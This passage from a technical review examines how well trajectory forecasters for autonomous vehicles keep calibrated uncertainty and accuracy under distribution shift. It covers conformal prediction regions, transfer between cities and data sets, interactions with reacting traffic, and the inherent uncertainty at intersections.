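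In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 1,000 trajectories at random for calibration and tested on the rest. They compared split conformal prediction with corrections meant to give 90 per cent coverage for at least 90 per cent of calibration sets, not just on average:

| Method | Average coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Radius at 6 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.1% | 55% | 24.0 |
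| Conformal, exact correction | 91.2% | 89% | 24.8 |
| Conformal, looser correction | 93.4% | 100% | 26.8 |
| Distributionally robust, 1 m added | 91.3% | 93% | 24.9 |
| Distributionally robust, 3 m added | 93.4% | 100% | 26.9 |

The conformal corrections use a higher rank in the sorted list of errors. Distributionally robust optimisation instead protects against every error distribution within a certain distance of the observed one. In the version tested here, each error may be up to r metres larger than in the calibration data, so the correction adds r to the radius. Adding 3 metres enlarges the disc's area by about a quarter. The larger disc has little benefit when the test data resemble the calibration data, since split conformal prediction typically falls short of the stated coverage by only about a percentage point with 1,000 calibration trajectories.

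Long and colleagues chose the 1 and 3 metres by hand, so the robust rows come with no guarantee for the true distribution. They also give a formula for a radius that would carry one:

$$r=\frac1m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2K}}$$

Here β is the accepted share of bad calibration sets, and m, which is usually unknown, is the lowest probability density of the error anywhere in its range. With 1,000 trajectories and β = 0.1, r would be 1.9 metres if errors were spread evenly from 0 to 50 metres. But if the density falls to 0.001 per metre anywhere, as it easily could among the rare large errors, r rises to 39 metres.

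Long and colleagues drew the regions for the whole forecast of one turning car. The radius grows from about 1 metre at half a second to about 27 metres at six seconds. The forecast continues straight ahead and misses the turn, but the true path stays inside the regions. As they point out, they calibrated each time step separately, so the coverage isn't guaranteed for the whole path. Over 12 time steps, the true path could leave the regions at some point in far more than 10 per cent of cases.

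Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, avoid this by giving each scene a single score. They divide each error by the typical error for that time step and road user, then take the largest result. Discs based on that score cover all time steps and road users at once, but they are usually larger.

### From straight roads to turns

Long and colleagues also tested calibration data from a different city. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, as the 90th-percentile errors are 23.9 metres in Boston and 23.7 metres in Singapore. The forecaster had learned nothing from Boston data, so it had no city-specific patterns that could fail in Singapore. The neural forecasters in the cross-city tests lost accuracy in the new city, so a radius calibrated in their home city would probably be too small there.

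They then calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning. The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, and the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to 66.9 per cent, well below the 90 per cent target.

To restore coverage, Long and colleagues specify in advance how different the new errors may be. One option is to assume that no error is more than η metres larger than before and add η to the radius. Another option also allows a share ρ of the errors to change by any amount. The radius is then

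$$q_{1-\delta+\rho}+\eta$$

where q is the quantile of the calibration errors. With δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and η = 5, one takes roughly the 95th percentile of the straight-driving errors and adds 5 metres. The results for turning vehicles were:

| Method | Assumed shift | Coverage | Radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | none | 66.9% | 20.3 |
| Conformal | up to 8 m | 91.8% | 31.1 |
| Distributionally robust | up to 8 m | 92.3% | 31.5 |
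| Conformal, average guarantee only | up to 5 m, and any change for 5% | 90.5% | 30.2 |
| Conformal | up to 5 m, and any change for 5% | 96.9% | 36.7 |
| Distributionally robust | up to 5 m, and any change for 5% | 94.1% | 33.1 |

The distributionally robust corrections more than double the area of the disc. Most of this increase is unavoidable, because the radius would need to be about 30 metres even if the turning errors were known perfectly. But the larger disc would also apply to vehicles going straight, for which 20 metres was enough.

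The harder problem is choosing the assumed shift. The assumed 8 metres is close to the actual gap of 9.5 metres between the two 90th percentiles, but nobody could have known that gap from recordings of straight driving alone. Long and colleagues acknowledge that all their corrections for shift need the size of the shift as an input, and they leave estimating it from data as an open problem.

### What other repairs must know about the new place

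**Reweighting** applies when the mix of scenes changes but the errors within each kind of scene do not. If turns make up 10 per cent of the calibration scenes and 40 per cent of the scenes in the new city, each turn counts four times as much in the quantile and each straight scene counts two thirds as much. The method requires knowing the ratio of new to old frequencies, and it can't help if the calibration set contains no turns, as in the experiment above.

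**Local bounds** limit the shift within small groups of similar situations. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible inputs into regions and assumes that the error distribution changes only gradually within each. If L limits how fast it changes and Δ is the region's diameter, at most LΔ of the probability can shift. For a miss rate of 10 per cent and an LΔ of 0.04, the method uses the 94th percentile of the errors in that region instead of the 90th. Smaller regions reduce this correction but leave fewer calibration scenes in each. L is an assumption about the new place, and the method gives no finite bound for a kind of junction with no calibration scenes.

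**Online updating** needs no advance knowledge. The car compares each forecast with what happened, then widens its regions after misses and narrows them after successes. But Rahaman and colleagues note that the guarantee is only an average over time. A car could reach 90 per cent coverage over an hour even if its regions missed constantly for six minutes in an unfamiliar district. Wang and colleagues note that the update always lags behind a sudden change. The error in a forecast six seconds ahead can be measured only six seconds later, by which time a car travelling at 50 km/h has covered 83 metres and may have left the junction.

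**Synthetic calibration data** can replace missing recordings. Rahaman and colleagues train a generative model on trajectories, or directly on forecasting errors, together with an observable condition such as traffic density or visibility. On the road, the car measures the condition, generates matching calibration data and recomputes its regions. An extra margin accounts for the difference between generated and real data. They report that this kept coverage valid under several kinds of shift in a simulator. For a new city, the measured condition would have to capture what is different there; traffic density, for example, would not show that cars drive on the left.

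### Scaling the region to the predicted uncertainty

The nuScenes discs have the same radius in every scene, so a car crawling in a queue gets as large a region as one approaching a junction at speed. The regions can fit each scene better if the forecaster estimates its own uncertainty. Its estimates set the shape and relative size of each region, and conformal prediction then rescales the regions to reach the stated coverage.

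*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, October 2026) does this for German motorways, using highD, a data set that drones recorded at six sites. The forecaster receives three seconds of motion, without a map, and predicts the next five. It predicts a mean and a variance for the vehicle's acceleration and turning rate at each time step, rather than predicting positions directly. It then draws samples from these distributions and converts each into a path with a simple physical model of a car.

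Chugh and Dorn compare several such forecasts, from five separately trained networks or from 20 dropout masks. The spread within and between them gives an aleatoric and an epistemic covariance, which add up to a total Σ. They score a position error e by

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e}$$

An error of 2 metres scores 2 where the predicted standard deviation in that direction is 1 metre, and 0.5 where it is 4 metres. With 685 calibration scenes and a 95 per cent target, the 652nd smallest score is the factor that multiplies the ellipse's axes. Each time step has its own factor.

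| | Five networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the mean path (m) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Coverage after conformal step (target 95%) | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Average width of region (m) | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| ECE before / after conformal step | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.11 |

Both versions reach the target, and the ensemble does so with smaller regions because its forecasts are more accurate. But reaching 95 per cent coverage doesn't mean that the whole distribution is calibrated. The ECE, computed over 19 coverage levels from 5 to 95 per cent, remains at 0.11, probably because a factor chosen for one level may not suit the others.

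Chugh and Dorn report that coverage before the conformal step was 62 per cent for the ensemble and 67 per cent for dropout. Their formulas indicate that these figures are for an ellipse of one standard deviation, which should contain 39 per cent of outcomes under a two-dimensional Gaussian. On that reading, the original forecasts were underconfident, as their calibration plot also shows for most levels, rather than severely overconfident, as the coverage figures alone suggest. The conformal step widened the ellipses by 34 per cent for the ensemble and 17 per cent for dropout, but a 95 per cent region of a Gaussian is 2.45 times as wide as the one-standard-deviation ellipse. The final regions were therefore, on average, only about half as wide as the 95 per cent regions implied by the raw forecasts.

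Scaling by total uncertainty could also help on unfamiliar roads. If the networks disagreed more there, the epistemic covariance would rise and the region would widen without any new calibration data. An SNGP's variance could serve the same purpose. The highway study doesn't test performance on unfamiliar roads, since its calibration and test scenes come from the same six sites. In its results, aleatoric uncertainty makes up most of the total, so a moderate rise in the epistemic part would widen the region only slightly.

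### When caution changes the traffic

Even in a familiar city, a car can invalidate its own calibration by changing how other drivers behave. Suppose a company computes the regions from recordings of traffic around a car that ignores uncertainty, then has the car avoid those regions. The car now brakes earlier and leaves larger gaps. Other drivers respond by pulling in ahead of it or waiting for it to move, so the forecast errors measured in the recordings no longer represent those in the new traffic. Tests on recorded data can't reveal this problem, because the recorded drivers don't react to the car's new behavior.

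Binny and Dixit measured the effect in a simulation of vehicles crossing a circular area. Each vehicle forecasts the others' motion and plans around them. In the first experiment, only one of two vehicles adds a conformal margin, with an accepted miss rate of 15 per cent. In the second, all three vehicles add one, with an accepted miss rate of 10 per cent. Success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

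| Experiment and method | Positions outside region | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two vehicles** | | | |
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| **Three vehicles** | | | |
| No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
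| Recalibrated repeatedly | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the car too cautious in the two-vehicle experiment, and some runs ended in deadlock. When there were three vehicles, positions fell outside the regions four times as often as intended. This understates the failure, because Binny and Dixit calibrate on the largest error in each run. For a given forecast length, nine runs in ten should therefore have had no positions outside the regions, and the overall share of positions outside them should have been well below 10 per cent. For the same reason, the 0.3 per cent in the two-vehicle experiment does not by itself prove that the car was too cautious, and the deadlocks and longer detours are better evidence.

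They repair this by repeating the calibration. The car drives with its current margin, records new interactions, computes a new margin from them and moves most of the way towards it. Whether the margin converges depends on how strongly the traffic reacts to it. Suppose the margin computed from new data is always 3 metres plus half the current margin. If the car starts from zero and adopts each new margin in full, its margins are 3, 4.5, 5.25 metres and so on, approaching 6 metres. If the rule were 3 metres plus 1.5 times the current margin, the margins would grow without limit. Binny and Dixit prove that the margin converges when a change in it, through its effect on the traffic, changes the next computed margin by a smaller amount.

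They don't measure whether their simulated traffic meets this condition. With three vehicles, the margins began to change again when they continued recalibrating without retraining, so the apparent solution was unstable. Repeating the process on public roads would be difficult because the first round requires a car that ignores uncertainty, and such a car often collided in the simulation. A company would have to run the early rounds in simulation and rely on the simulated drivers to react as real ones do.

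Wang and colleagues, who proposed the local bounds, address the same problem within the planner. Their forecaster takes the car's planned controls as an input, so it can predict, for example, that a pedestrian will wait if the car keeps going. The planner finds the best plan for fixed error bounds, updates the bounds to match that plan, and repeats. They report success rates above 99.5 per cent in simulated encounters with pedestrians. The method accounts for reactions the forecaster has learned, but these may be wrong in a new city.

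### Can a planner use a 27-metre region?

A disc with a radius of 27 metres covers about 2,300 square metres, which is larger than many junctions. A planner that had to keep its car outside such a disc around every approaching car could hardly ever turn across traffic.

One reply is that the car replans several times a second and needs only a rough prediction of the distant future. The region's radius is about 1 metre at half a second ahead, and the region for a later moment shrinks as that moment approaches. Replanning works when the car can still slow down or stop, but it helps less with a turn across oncoming traffic, which commits the car for several seconds.

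The regions could also be large because the forecaster is crude, since it assumes constant speed and heading. On the motorway, the learned forecaster's regions were only 2 to 3 metres wide on average, though that figure includes the early time steps and motorway traffic is much easier to predict. In the city, a learned forecaster may help less than expected. On nuScenes, CoverNet's top path has an average error of 10.9 metres at six seconds, compared with 11.5 metres for constant speed and heading. The two tests use different samples, but the similar errors suggest that a single disc around CoverNet's top path would also be very large.

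A single disc fits poorly when a driver may either turn or go straight, because it also has to cover the space between the two paths. Measuring each error from the nearest of several predicted paths would give several smaller discs. For the SNGP without prior, the best of five paths has half the average error of the top path. Five discs of half the radius have 25 per cent more total area than the single disc, so the benefit depends on how much they overlap and whether they stay out of the lane the planner needs.

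With anchors, the region can instead be a set of paths. The score is then one minus the probability of the correct anchor, and the set contains every anchor whose probability exceeds the resulting threshold. Long and colleagues applied this method to photographs, and their sets averaged 1.8 labels out of 1,000 at 90 per cent coverage. CoverNet's sets would be far larger, because the correct anchor has an average rank of 15.6. But they would follow the roads, and they would be smaller in scenes where the forecaster is confident.

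A region also contains less information than a planner could use. Half of the true positions on nuScenes lie within 9.4 metres of the forecast, but a 90 per cent disc doesn't show how probability varies inside it. Keeping out of the disc limits the risk at that moment to about 10 per cent on average, but the risk of a particular manoeuvre may be far lower. Estimating that risk still requires calibrated probabilities for the individual paths.

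## Newer transformer forecasters on unfamiliar roads

The SNGP experiments build on CoverNet, a forecaster from 2020. Most newer forecasters are transformers, networks that compute how much each road user and each piece of the map should influence a prediction. They are much more accurate. CoverNet's minADE₅ on nuScenes is 2.34 metres, while *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.96 metres for a transformer called MTR, although MTR received two seconds of history instead of one and was tested on different scenes. A model this accurate might also work better on unfamiliar roads.

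### Three ways of holding out unusual scenes

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) used about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's data to test four transformers: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and a version of MTR reduced from 60 million to 27.2 million. A fifth, naive model learned only from the motion of the ego vehicle (the car that made the recording), without a map or the positions of other road users.

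They split the same scenarios in four ways. Each time, the models trained on 70 per cent of the scenarios, with 15 per cent of the same kind for validation (the seen scenes) and 15 per cent for testing (the unseen scenes). A uniform split picks the test scenes at random. The other three pick

- scenes with the most background agents, which are road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle's behaviour;
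- scenes with the highest risk scores, for example because several vehicles cross the ego vehicle's intended path;
- scenes with unfamiliar road layouts.

The table gives the change in minFDE₆, the final error of the best of six paths, from seen to unseen scenes:

| Model | Uniform split | Many background agents | Risky scenes | Unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
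| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Mean of all five | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |

The published means include the naive model. The means for the four transformers alone are 0.4, 23, 13 and 17 per cent. Newer forecasters get worse in unusual scenes but remain far more accurate than the naive model. On unfamiliar layouts, Wayformer's final error is 2.9 metres and the naive model's is 7.7.

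The background-agent result is hard to interpret. The method description has the background agents removed from copies of the crowded scenes, but the appendix describes test scenes full of them. Collision rates for three of the transformers fell by more than a third, which is consistent with removal because there would be fewer road users to hit. The naive model's error also rose by 12 per cent, although its inputs don't include other road users. The vehicles in these scenes must therefore move in ways that are harder to predict, whether or not the background agents were removed.

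In risky scenes, distance errors rose least, but the collision rate rose by 26 per cent on average. The collision rate is the share of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path.

### The unfamiliar roads were simple ones

To find unusual layouts, Navarro and colleagues converted each map into a graph, summarised the graph's shape as a list of numbers and used these lists to group the maps into ten clusters. They held out the clusters with the highest silhouette scores, which are those whose members most resemble one another and differ most from the other maps.

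The roads selected this way were mostly long, parallel corridors with few crossings, where cars travel fast and straight ahead. The naive model's final error fell by 4.6 per cent on these roads, while the errors of the four transformers rose by 7.6 to 36.6 per cent. A model that has learned to use maps can therefore do worse on a simple road whose map looks unlike those in its training data.

The naive model's average error stayed about the same, and its miss rate, the share of scenarios in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one, rose by 7 per cent. The contrast with the transformers may have another explanation. Much of the naive model's error probably comes from turns that it can't anticipate without a map, and corridors have few turns. The transformers already predict many turns correctly, so more of their remaining error may come from changes in speed, which matter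 more in fast traffic. In that case, their errors could be higher on corridors even if they had been trained on plenty of them. Testing the transformers from the uniform split on the same corridor scenes would settle the question, but Navarro and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Among the four transformers, the larger the model, the less performance it lost on unfamiliar layouts. This may be due to size or to the particular designs. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

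### Why quality and stability rank the models in opposite orders

Navarro and colleagues condense their results into two scores. Both divide a reference error by the model's error, so values above 1 mean that the model beats the reference. For each error measure m, they take the geometric mean of the ratios for seen and unseen scenes, then average over the five measures in the set M:

$$r=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

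The quality score compares a model with the naive model on the same split, while the stability score compares it with its own result on the uniform split. On unfamiliar layouts, for example, Wayformer's minFDE₆ contributes 2.78 to the quality average and 0.82 to the stability average, because its error is much lower than the naive model's but higher than its own on the uniform split.

Averaging each model's scores over the three unusual splits gives:

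| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly inverse, so a developer who chose by stability alone would pick the worst forecaster in the table. As Navarro and colleagues point out, the formulas don't require the rankings to be inverse, and one model could lead both. But a model becomes accurate by using the map and the surrounding traffic, so its accuracy suffers when these change. The naive model uses neither, and its accuracy is already low, so it can't fall much.

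A high stability score can also hide a real loss of accuracy. MTR scores 0.99 on the background-agent split, although its final error rises by 21 per cent from seen to unseen scenes. The score is high because the collision rate, one of the five measures, falls sharply. Without the collision rate, the score would be 0.93.

Quality has a different problem, because the naive model used as its reference performs differently in each split. On seen scenes, the naive model's final error is 10.6 metres in the uniform split and 8.0 metres in the road-layout split. Easier scenes can't account for the gap, because both splits divide up the same scenarios and the naive model's error is low on both parts of the road-layout split. The naive model probably trained better for the road-layout split. Its lower error largely explains why MTR's quality drops from 2.31 in the uniform split to 1.84 on unfamiliar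 layouts, since MTR's own errors changed much less.

### Little evidence about confidence

Only one of the five measures, BrierFDE, uses the probabilities that a model gives its paths. It adds a penalty to the final error of the best path:

$$\text{BrierFDE}=\text{minFDE}_6+(1-p)^2$$

Here p is the probability of that path. The penalty can't exceed 1, while the transformers' final errors are 2 to 5 metres, so the score depends mostly on distance.

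Subtracting minFDE₆ from BrierFDE gives the average penalty. For AutoBot it is 0.694 or 0.695 in every split, on both seen and unseen scenes. A forecaster that always gave each of its six paths a probability of 1/6 would have a penalty of (5/6)², or 0.694. AutoBot's probabilities in this experiment therefore seem to contain no information about which path is likely, even though it ranks second on quality.

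For the other three transformers, the penalty rises slightly on unfamiliar layouts, from 0.48 to 0.52 for Wayformer and from 0.53 to 0.56 for MTR. The models gave the best path a little less probability on these layouts. They may have spread probability more evenly across the paths, as they should, or may have given more of it to a wrong path. The benchmark includes neither ECE nor NLL, so the results don't show which.

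### From one data set to another

Seen and unseen scenes in *ControlledShifts* share the same sensors and map format. A different data set changes these too, along with the cities and the rules for selecting scenes. Feng and colleagues converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's data to a common format, with two seconds of history and six to predict. They then trained AutoBot, Wayformer and a full-sized MTR on each. MTR's BrierFDE was:

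| Training data | Samples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

How well a model transfers between the two datasets depends heavily on the direction. On nuScenes, the Waymo-trained model scores only 8 per cent worse than the nuScenes-trained model, but on Waymo's data, the nuScenes-trained model has more than three times the error of the Waymo-trained one.

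Waymo is the largest of the three data sets, but its data also transferred best when Feng and colleagues gave AutoBot 30,000 samples from each. They attribute this to variety, since turns are about twice as common in the Waymo set as in the other two. Increasing the Waymo samples from 30,000 to 1.8 million improved AutoBot's score from 4.42 to 3.73 on nuScenes and from 4.04 to 3.23 on Argoverse 2. But 30,000 local samples, a sixtieth as many, did better still, with scores of 3.38 and 2.90.

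Part of this advantage may come from matching map conventions and annotation habits rather than from learning how people drive locally. Feng and colleagues checked this within a single data set, nuPlan, and found that AutoBot still lost accuracy when only the city changed.

Combining all three data sets helped most on nuScenes, the smallest. MTR's score there improved from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns and from 4.82 to 3.53 for right turns, but got slightly worse for stationary vehicles. It barely improved (4.25 to 4.20) on the hardest scenes, where simple extrapolation of past motion misses by 50 metres or more.

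In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) try to predict how well training on one data set will transfer to another. They train one network to summarise scenes from 24 data sets, fit a Gaussian distribution to each set's summaries and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these distributions. The divergence depends on the order of the two sets, so it can reflect transfer that works better in one direction. Across 552 pairs, a smaller divergence was associated with better transfer. A developer could use the method to choose training data for a new city, but only after making some recordings there. The tests also cover only three seconds of future motion, and many turns take longer than that.

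### Describing paths as polynomials

Data sets store a path as a list of points, and a large network can learn quirks of the list, such as tracking noise or the spacing of map points. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, replace the points with smooth curves:

$$x(\tau)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\binom{N}{n}\tau^n(1-\tau)^{N-n}\,\omega_n$$

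The control points ω_n set the shape of the path, and x moves along it as τ goes from 0 to 1. Five seconds of history need six control points instead of 50 recorded positions, and a piece of lane needs four. The predicted path is also a polynomial, of degree six.

They compared the resulting model, EP-Q, with two transformers that use lists of points, QCNet and Forecast-MAE. EP-Q is itself a transformer, but has only 334,000 parameters, against 7.6 million and 1.9 million. All three trained on Argoverse 2 and faced Waymo's scenes, after the researchers had equalised the history length and removed map details that only one data set provides. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, added the reverse direction, which makes it possible to compare models on the same test scenes. Errors are in metres, over 4.1 seconds:

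| Test set and model | minADE₁, trained there | minADE₁, trained on the other | minFDE₆, trained there | minFDE₆, trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | | | | |
| QCNet | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.89 | 1.74 | 0.83 | 1.54 |
| EP-Q | 0.82 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| **Argoverse 2** | | | | |
| QCNet | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 1.37 |
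| EP-Q | 1.16 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.20 |

The 2024 paper emphasises that EP-Q's minADE₁ fell by 1.9 per cent when it moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo. This overstates how well EP-Q transfers, because every model trained on Waymo also has a lower minADE₁ there than its counterpart has on Argoverse 2. On the same Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raises EP-Q's minADE₁ by 39 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for QCNet and 96 per cent for Forecast-MAE, which is still a clear advantage for the top path. For the best of six paths on Waymo, QCNet's error remains lower than EP-Q's and rises by about as much (45 against 43 per cent).

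EP-Q's training targets partly explain its robustness. It learns to predict every road user in a scene, not just one selected vehicle. With only the selected vehicle as a target, its minADE₁ on Waymo was 1.36 metres instead of 1.14, and QCNet's was 1.63 instead of 1.32. Small size alone doesn't explain EP-Q's robustness, since smaller versions of QCNet and Forecast-MAE still lost more accuracy.

The training loss gives little reason to expect calibrated probabilities. One of its terms is the average error of the predicted paths, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a driver turns 70 per cent of the time, and the wrong path is 10 metres off. If the model gives the turn a probability p, the expected value of this term is 7 − 4p, which is lowest at p = 1, even though the correct probability is 0.7.

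### Emergency vehicles, and a baseline that learns nothing

Traffic can also become unfamiliar on an ordinary street when an ambulance arrives. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN-Bench*, simulated seven such encounters, including cars clearing a lane and an emergency vehicle crossing against a red light or a stop sign. They tested seven released forecasters without further training. The best, DeMo with an add-on called RealMotion, had an average error of 1.88 metres over five seconds, which was higher than the 1.44 metres they got by assuming every vehicle keeps its current velocity.

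The simulation may favour the constant-velocity model. Zhu and colleagues score every vehicle, and in some encounters cars pull over and stop, after which the constant-velocity model predicts them perfectly. The simulated drivers also adjust their speed towards fixed targets. Three of the learned models had been trained on motorway data and never on city streets. Each encounter is a single recording on one map, so the 7,062 test samples overlap heavily. The hardest case, a stop-sign crossing with cross traffic, accounts for only 340 of them.

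The four models trained on Argoverse 2 did much better when scored on the best of their six paths, with average errors of 0.61 to 0.74 metres. Constant velocity offers only one path, so comparing it with these scores isn't fair, but they show that the models often included a good path without ranking it first. A gap between the top-ranked path and the best of six is normal even on familiar roads. In the Argoverse 2 competition, QCNet's average error is 1.70 metres for its top-ranked path and 0.64 for its best of six. DeMo's gap among the emergency vehicles is somewhat wider, with errors of 2.01 and 0.61 metres. Zhu and colleagues score only distances, so it is unknown whether DeMo's probabilities were also less reliable there.

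## Why intersections are hard, and whether they are hardest

In the emergency-vehicle tests, seven of the nine methods had their largest errors where the emergency vehicle crossed an intersection with stop signs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding drivers still negotiating the intersection with one another while responding to the emergency vehicle. Manas and colleagues write that uncertainty is "inherently higher" at ordinary intersections too. This could mean that drivers are less predictable there or that models have learned less about intersections, and more recordings would help only with the second problem.

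### What a perfect forecast looks like at a junction

Suppose that 60 per cent of the cars approaching a junction go straight on, 25 per cent turn right and 15 per cent turn left, and that nothing in their motion so far distinguishes them. The best possible forecast gives these manoeuvres probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and its entropy is

$$-(0.60\ln 0.60+0.25\ln 0.25+0.15\ln 0.15)=0.94\text{ nats}$$

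The maximum entropy for three outcomes is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Between junctions, a car might keep to its lane with probability 0.97 and do one of two other things with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of only 0.15 nats. If these probabilities are correct, all of this uncertainty is aleatoric.

Scarce data add epistemic uncertainty on top. After 20 recorded cars, the standard error of the left-turn share is about 8 percentage points, and after 2,000 it is 0.8. Two networks trained on few such recordings may therefore disagree. Suppose one has the correct probabilities and the other gives 0.15 to going straight, 0.25 to a right turn and 0.60 to a left turn:

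| Situation | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between junctions, ample data | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Junction, ample data | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Junction, two networks that disagree | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

More recordings would bring the networks into agreement, and the total would fall to 0.94 but no further. Even the perfect forecaster's top choice is wrong for 40 per cent of the cars, so a calibrated forecast at this junction should stay broad. A forecaster that gave 0.90 to going straight, 0.07 to a right turn and 0.03 to a left turn would be right just as often with its top choice, but its average NLL would be 1.25 instead of 0.94.

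A forecaster has to predict a car's speed as well as its manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre at the junction has four equally likely speed profiles, they add ln 4, or 1.39 nats, bringing the total uncertainty to 2.32 nats. In stop-and-go traffic between junctions, a car with eight equally likely speed profiles has a total of 2.23 nats. When speed is included, the junction may be barely less predictable than the queue leading up to it.

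### Five causes and the evidence for them

| Cause | Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Several manoeuvres are reasonable after the same approach | Aleatoric | Nothing, until the driver begins to act |
| The training data contain few turns | Epistemic | More recordings of turns |
| Layouts and right-of-way rules differ between cities | Epistemic, due to a shift | Recordings from the new city |
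| The input lacks signal colours or signs of a driver's intention | Aleatoric for that input | A better input |
| The car's own estimate of the map is poor | Aleatoric if something blocks the view, epistemic if the map network lacks training | A clearer view, or more training |

Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026), in *PRISA*, used roadside lidar to forecast traffic at a signal-controlled junction in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Their forecaster used 1.6 seconds of motion to predict the next 2.4. It initially predicted that slowing or turning vehicles would go straight on, which produced false warnings of conflicts with crossing traffic. This could be because a vehicle's early motion fits several reasonable paths, and going straight is the most likely of them. But the forecaster had trained on only 20 minutes of traffic at this site, so its training data may also have included too few turns.

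Bang and colleagues suggest that these errors partly explain why the system flagged 783 pairs of vehicles for crossing or lane-change conflicts in Chattanooga, compared with 218 and 96 at two junctions in a public data set. But Chattanooga also had far more vehicle tracks (842, compared with 207 and 123). It had 0.93 flagged pairs per vehicle, while the other two junctions had 1.05 and 0.78.

Bang and colleagues also call constant-velocity forecasts competitive because most junction traffic goes straight. Those forecasts beat one of the three learned models tested, but their average error was 3.6 to 4.6 times that of the best one. Bang and colleagues add that constant velocity does much worse on turns, though they don't give separate figures.

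Intersections are hard partly because the training data contain few turns. The clearest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' comparison of data sets. Adding the Argoverse 2 and Waymo data to nuScenes lowered MTR's error score on nuScenes by 42 per cent for left turns and 27 per cent for right turns. A good part of the original error must have been epistemic, since more data removed it.

In *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections*, Chao, Haß and colleagues (2026) measured prediction errors on turns at a single junction in Munich, using about 90 minutes of recordings. Two seconds ahead, a simple recurrent network had an average error of 0.55 metres over all paths and 0.64 metres, or 17 per cent more, over paths whose heading changed by more than 15 degrees. For constant-velocity forecasts, the difference was 18 per cent, so training on this junction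 reduced the errors on curved paths and on all paths by about the same proportion.

Chao and colleagues also penalised the network during training for predicting positions far from a lane centre or too close to another road user. Five seconds ahead, the two penalties together lowered the average error from 2.84 to 2.27 metres and the average distance from the nearest lane centre from 6.12 to 4.74 metres. That would make lane knowledge useful at junctions, as drivability is in the informative priors. But the paper's text and results table disagree about the error at two seconds. In the text, the penalties lower it from 0.97 to 0.79 metres, while in the table they raise it from 0.55 to 0.94. The recordings also include pedestrians, who have no reason to follow lane centres.

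**Different layouts and rules.** The tests between Boston and Singapore showed a clear loss of accuracy, but neither study split its results by type of road, so the share due to junctions is unknown. Different rules can matter even where the streets look the same. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) proposes counting how often predicted paths run a red light. It notes that many junctions allow a right turn on red after yielding, although its own experiments do not allow this. In a city that forbids turning on red, a forecaster trained where it is allowed would predict that a waiting car will move sooner than it does.

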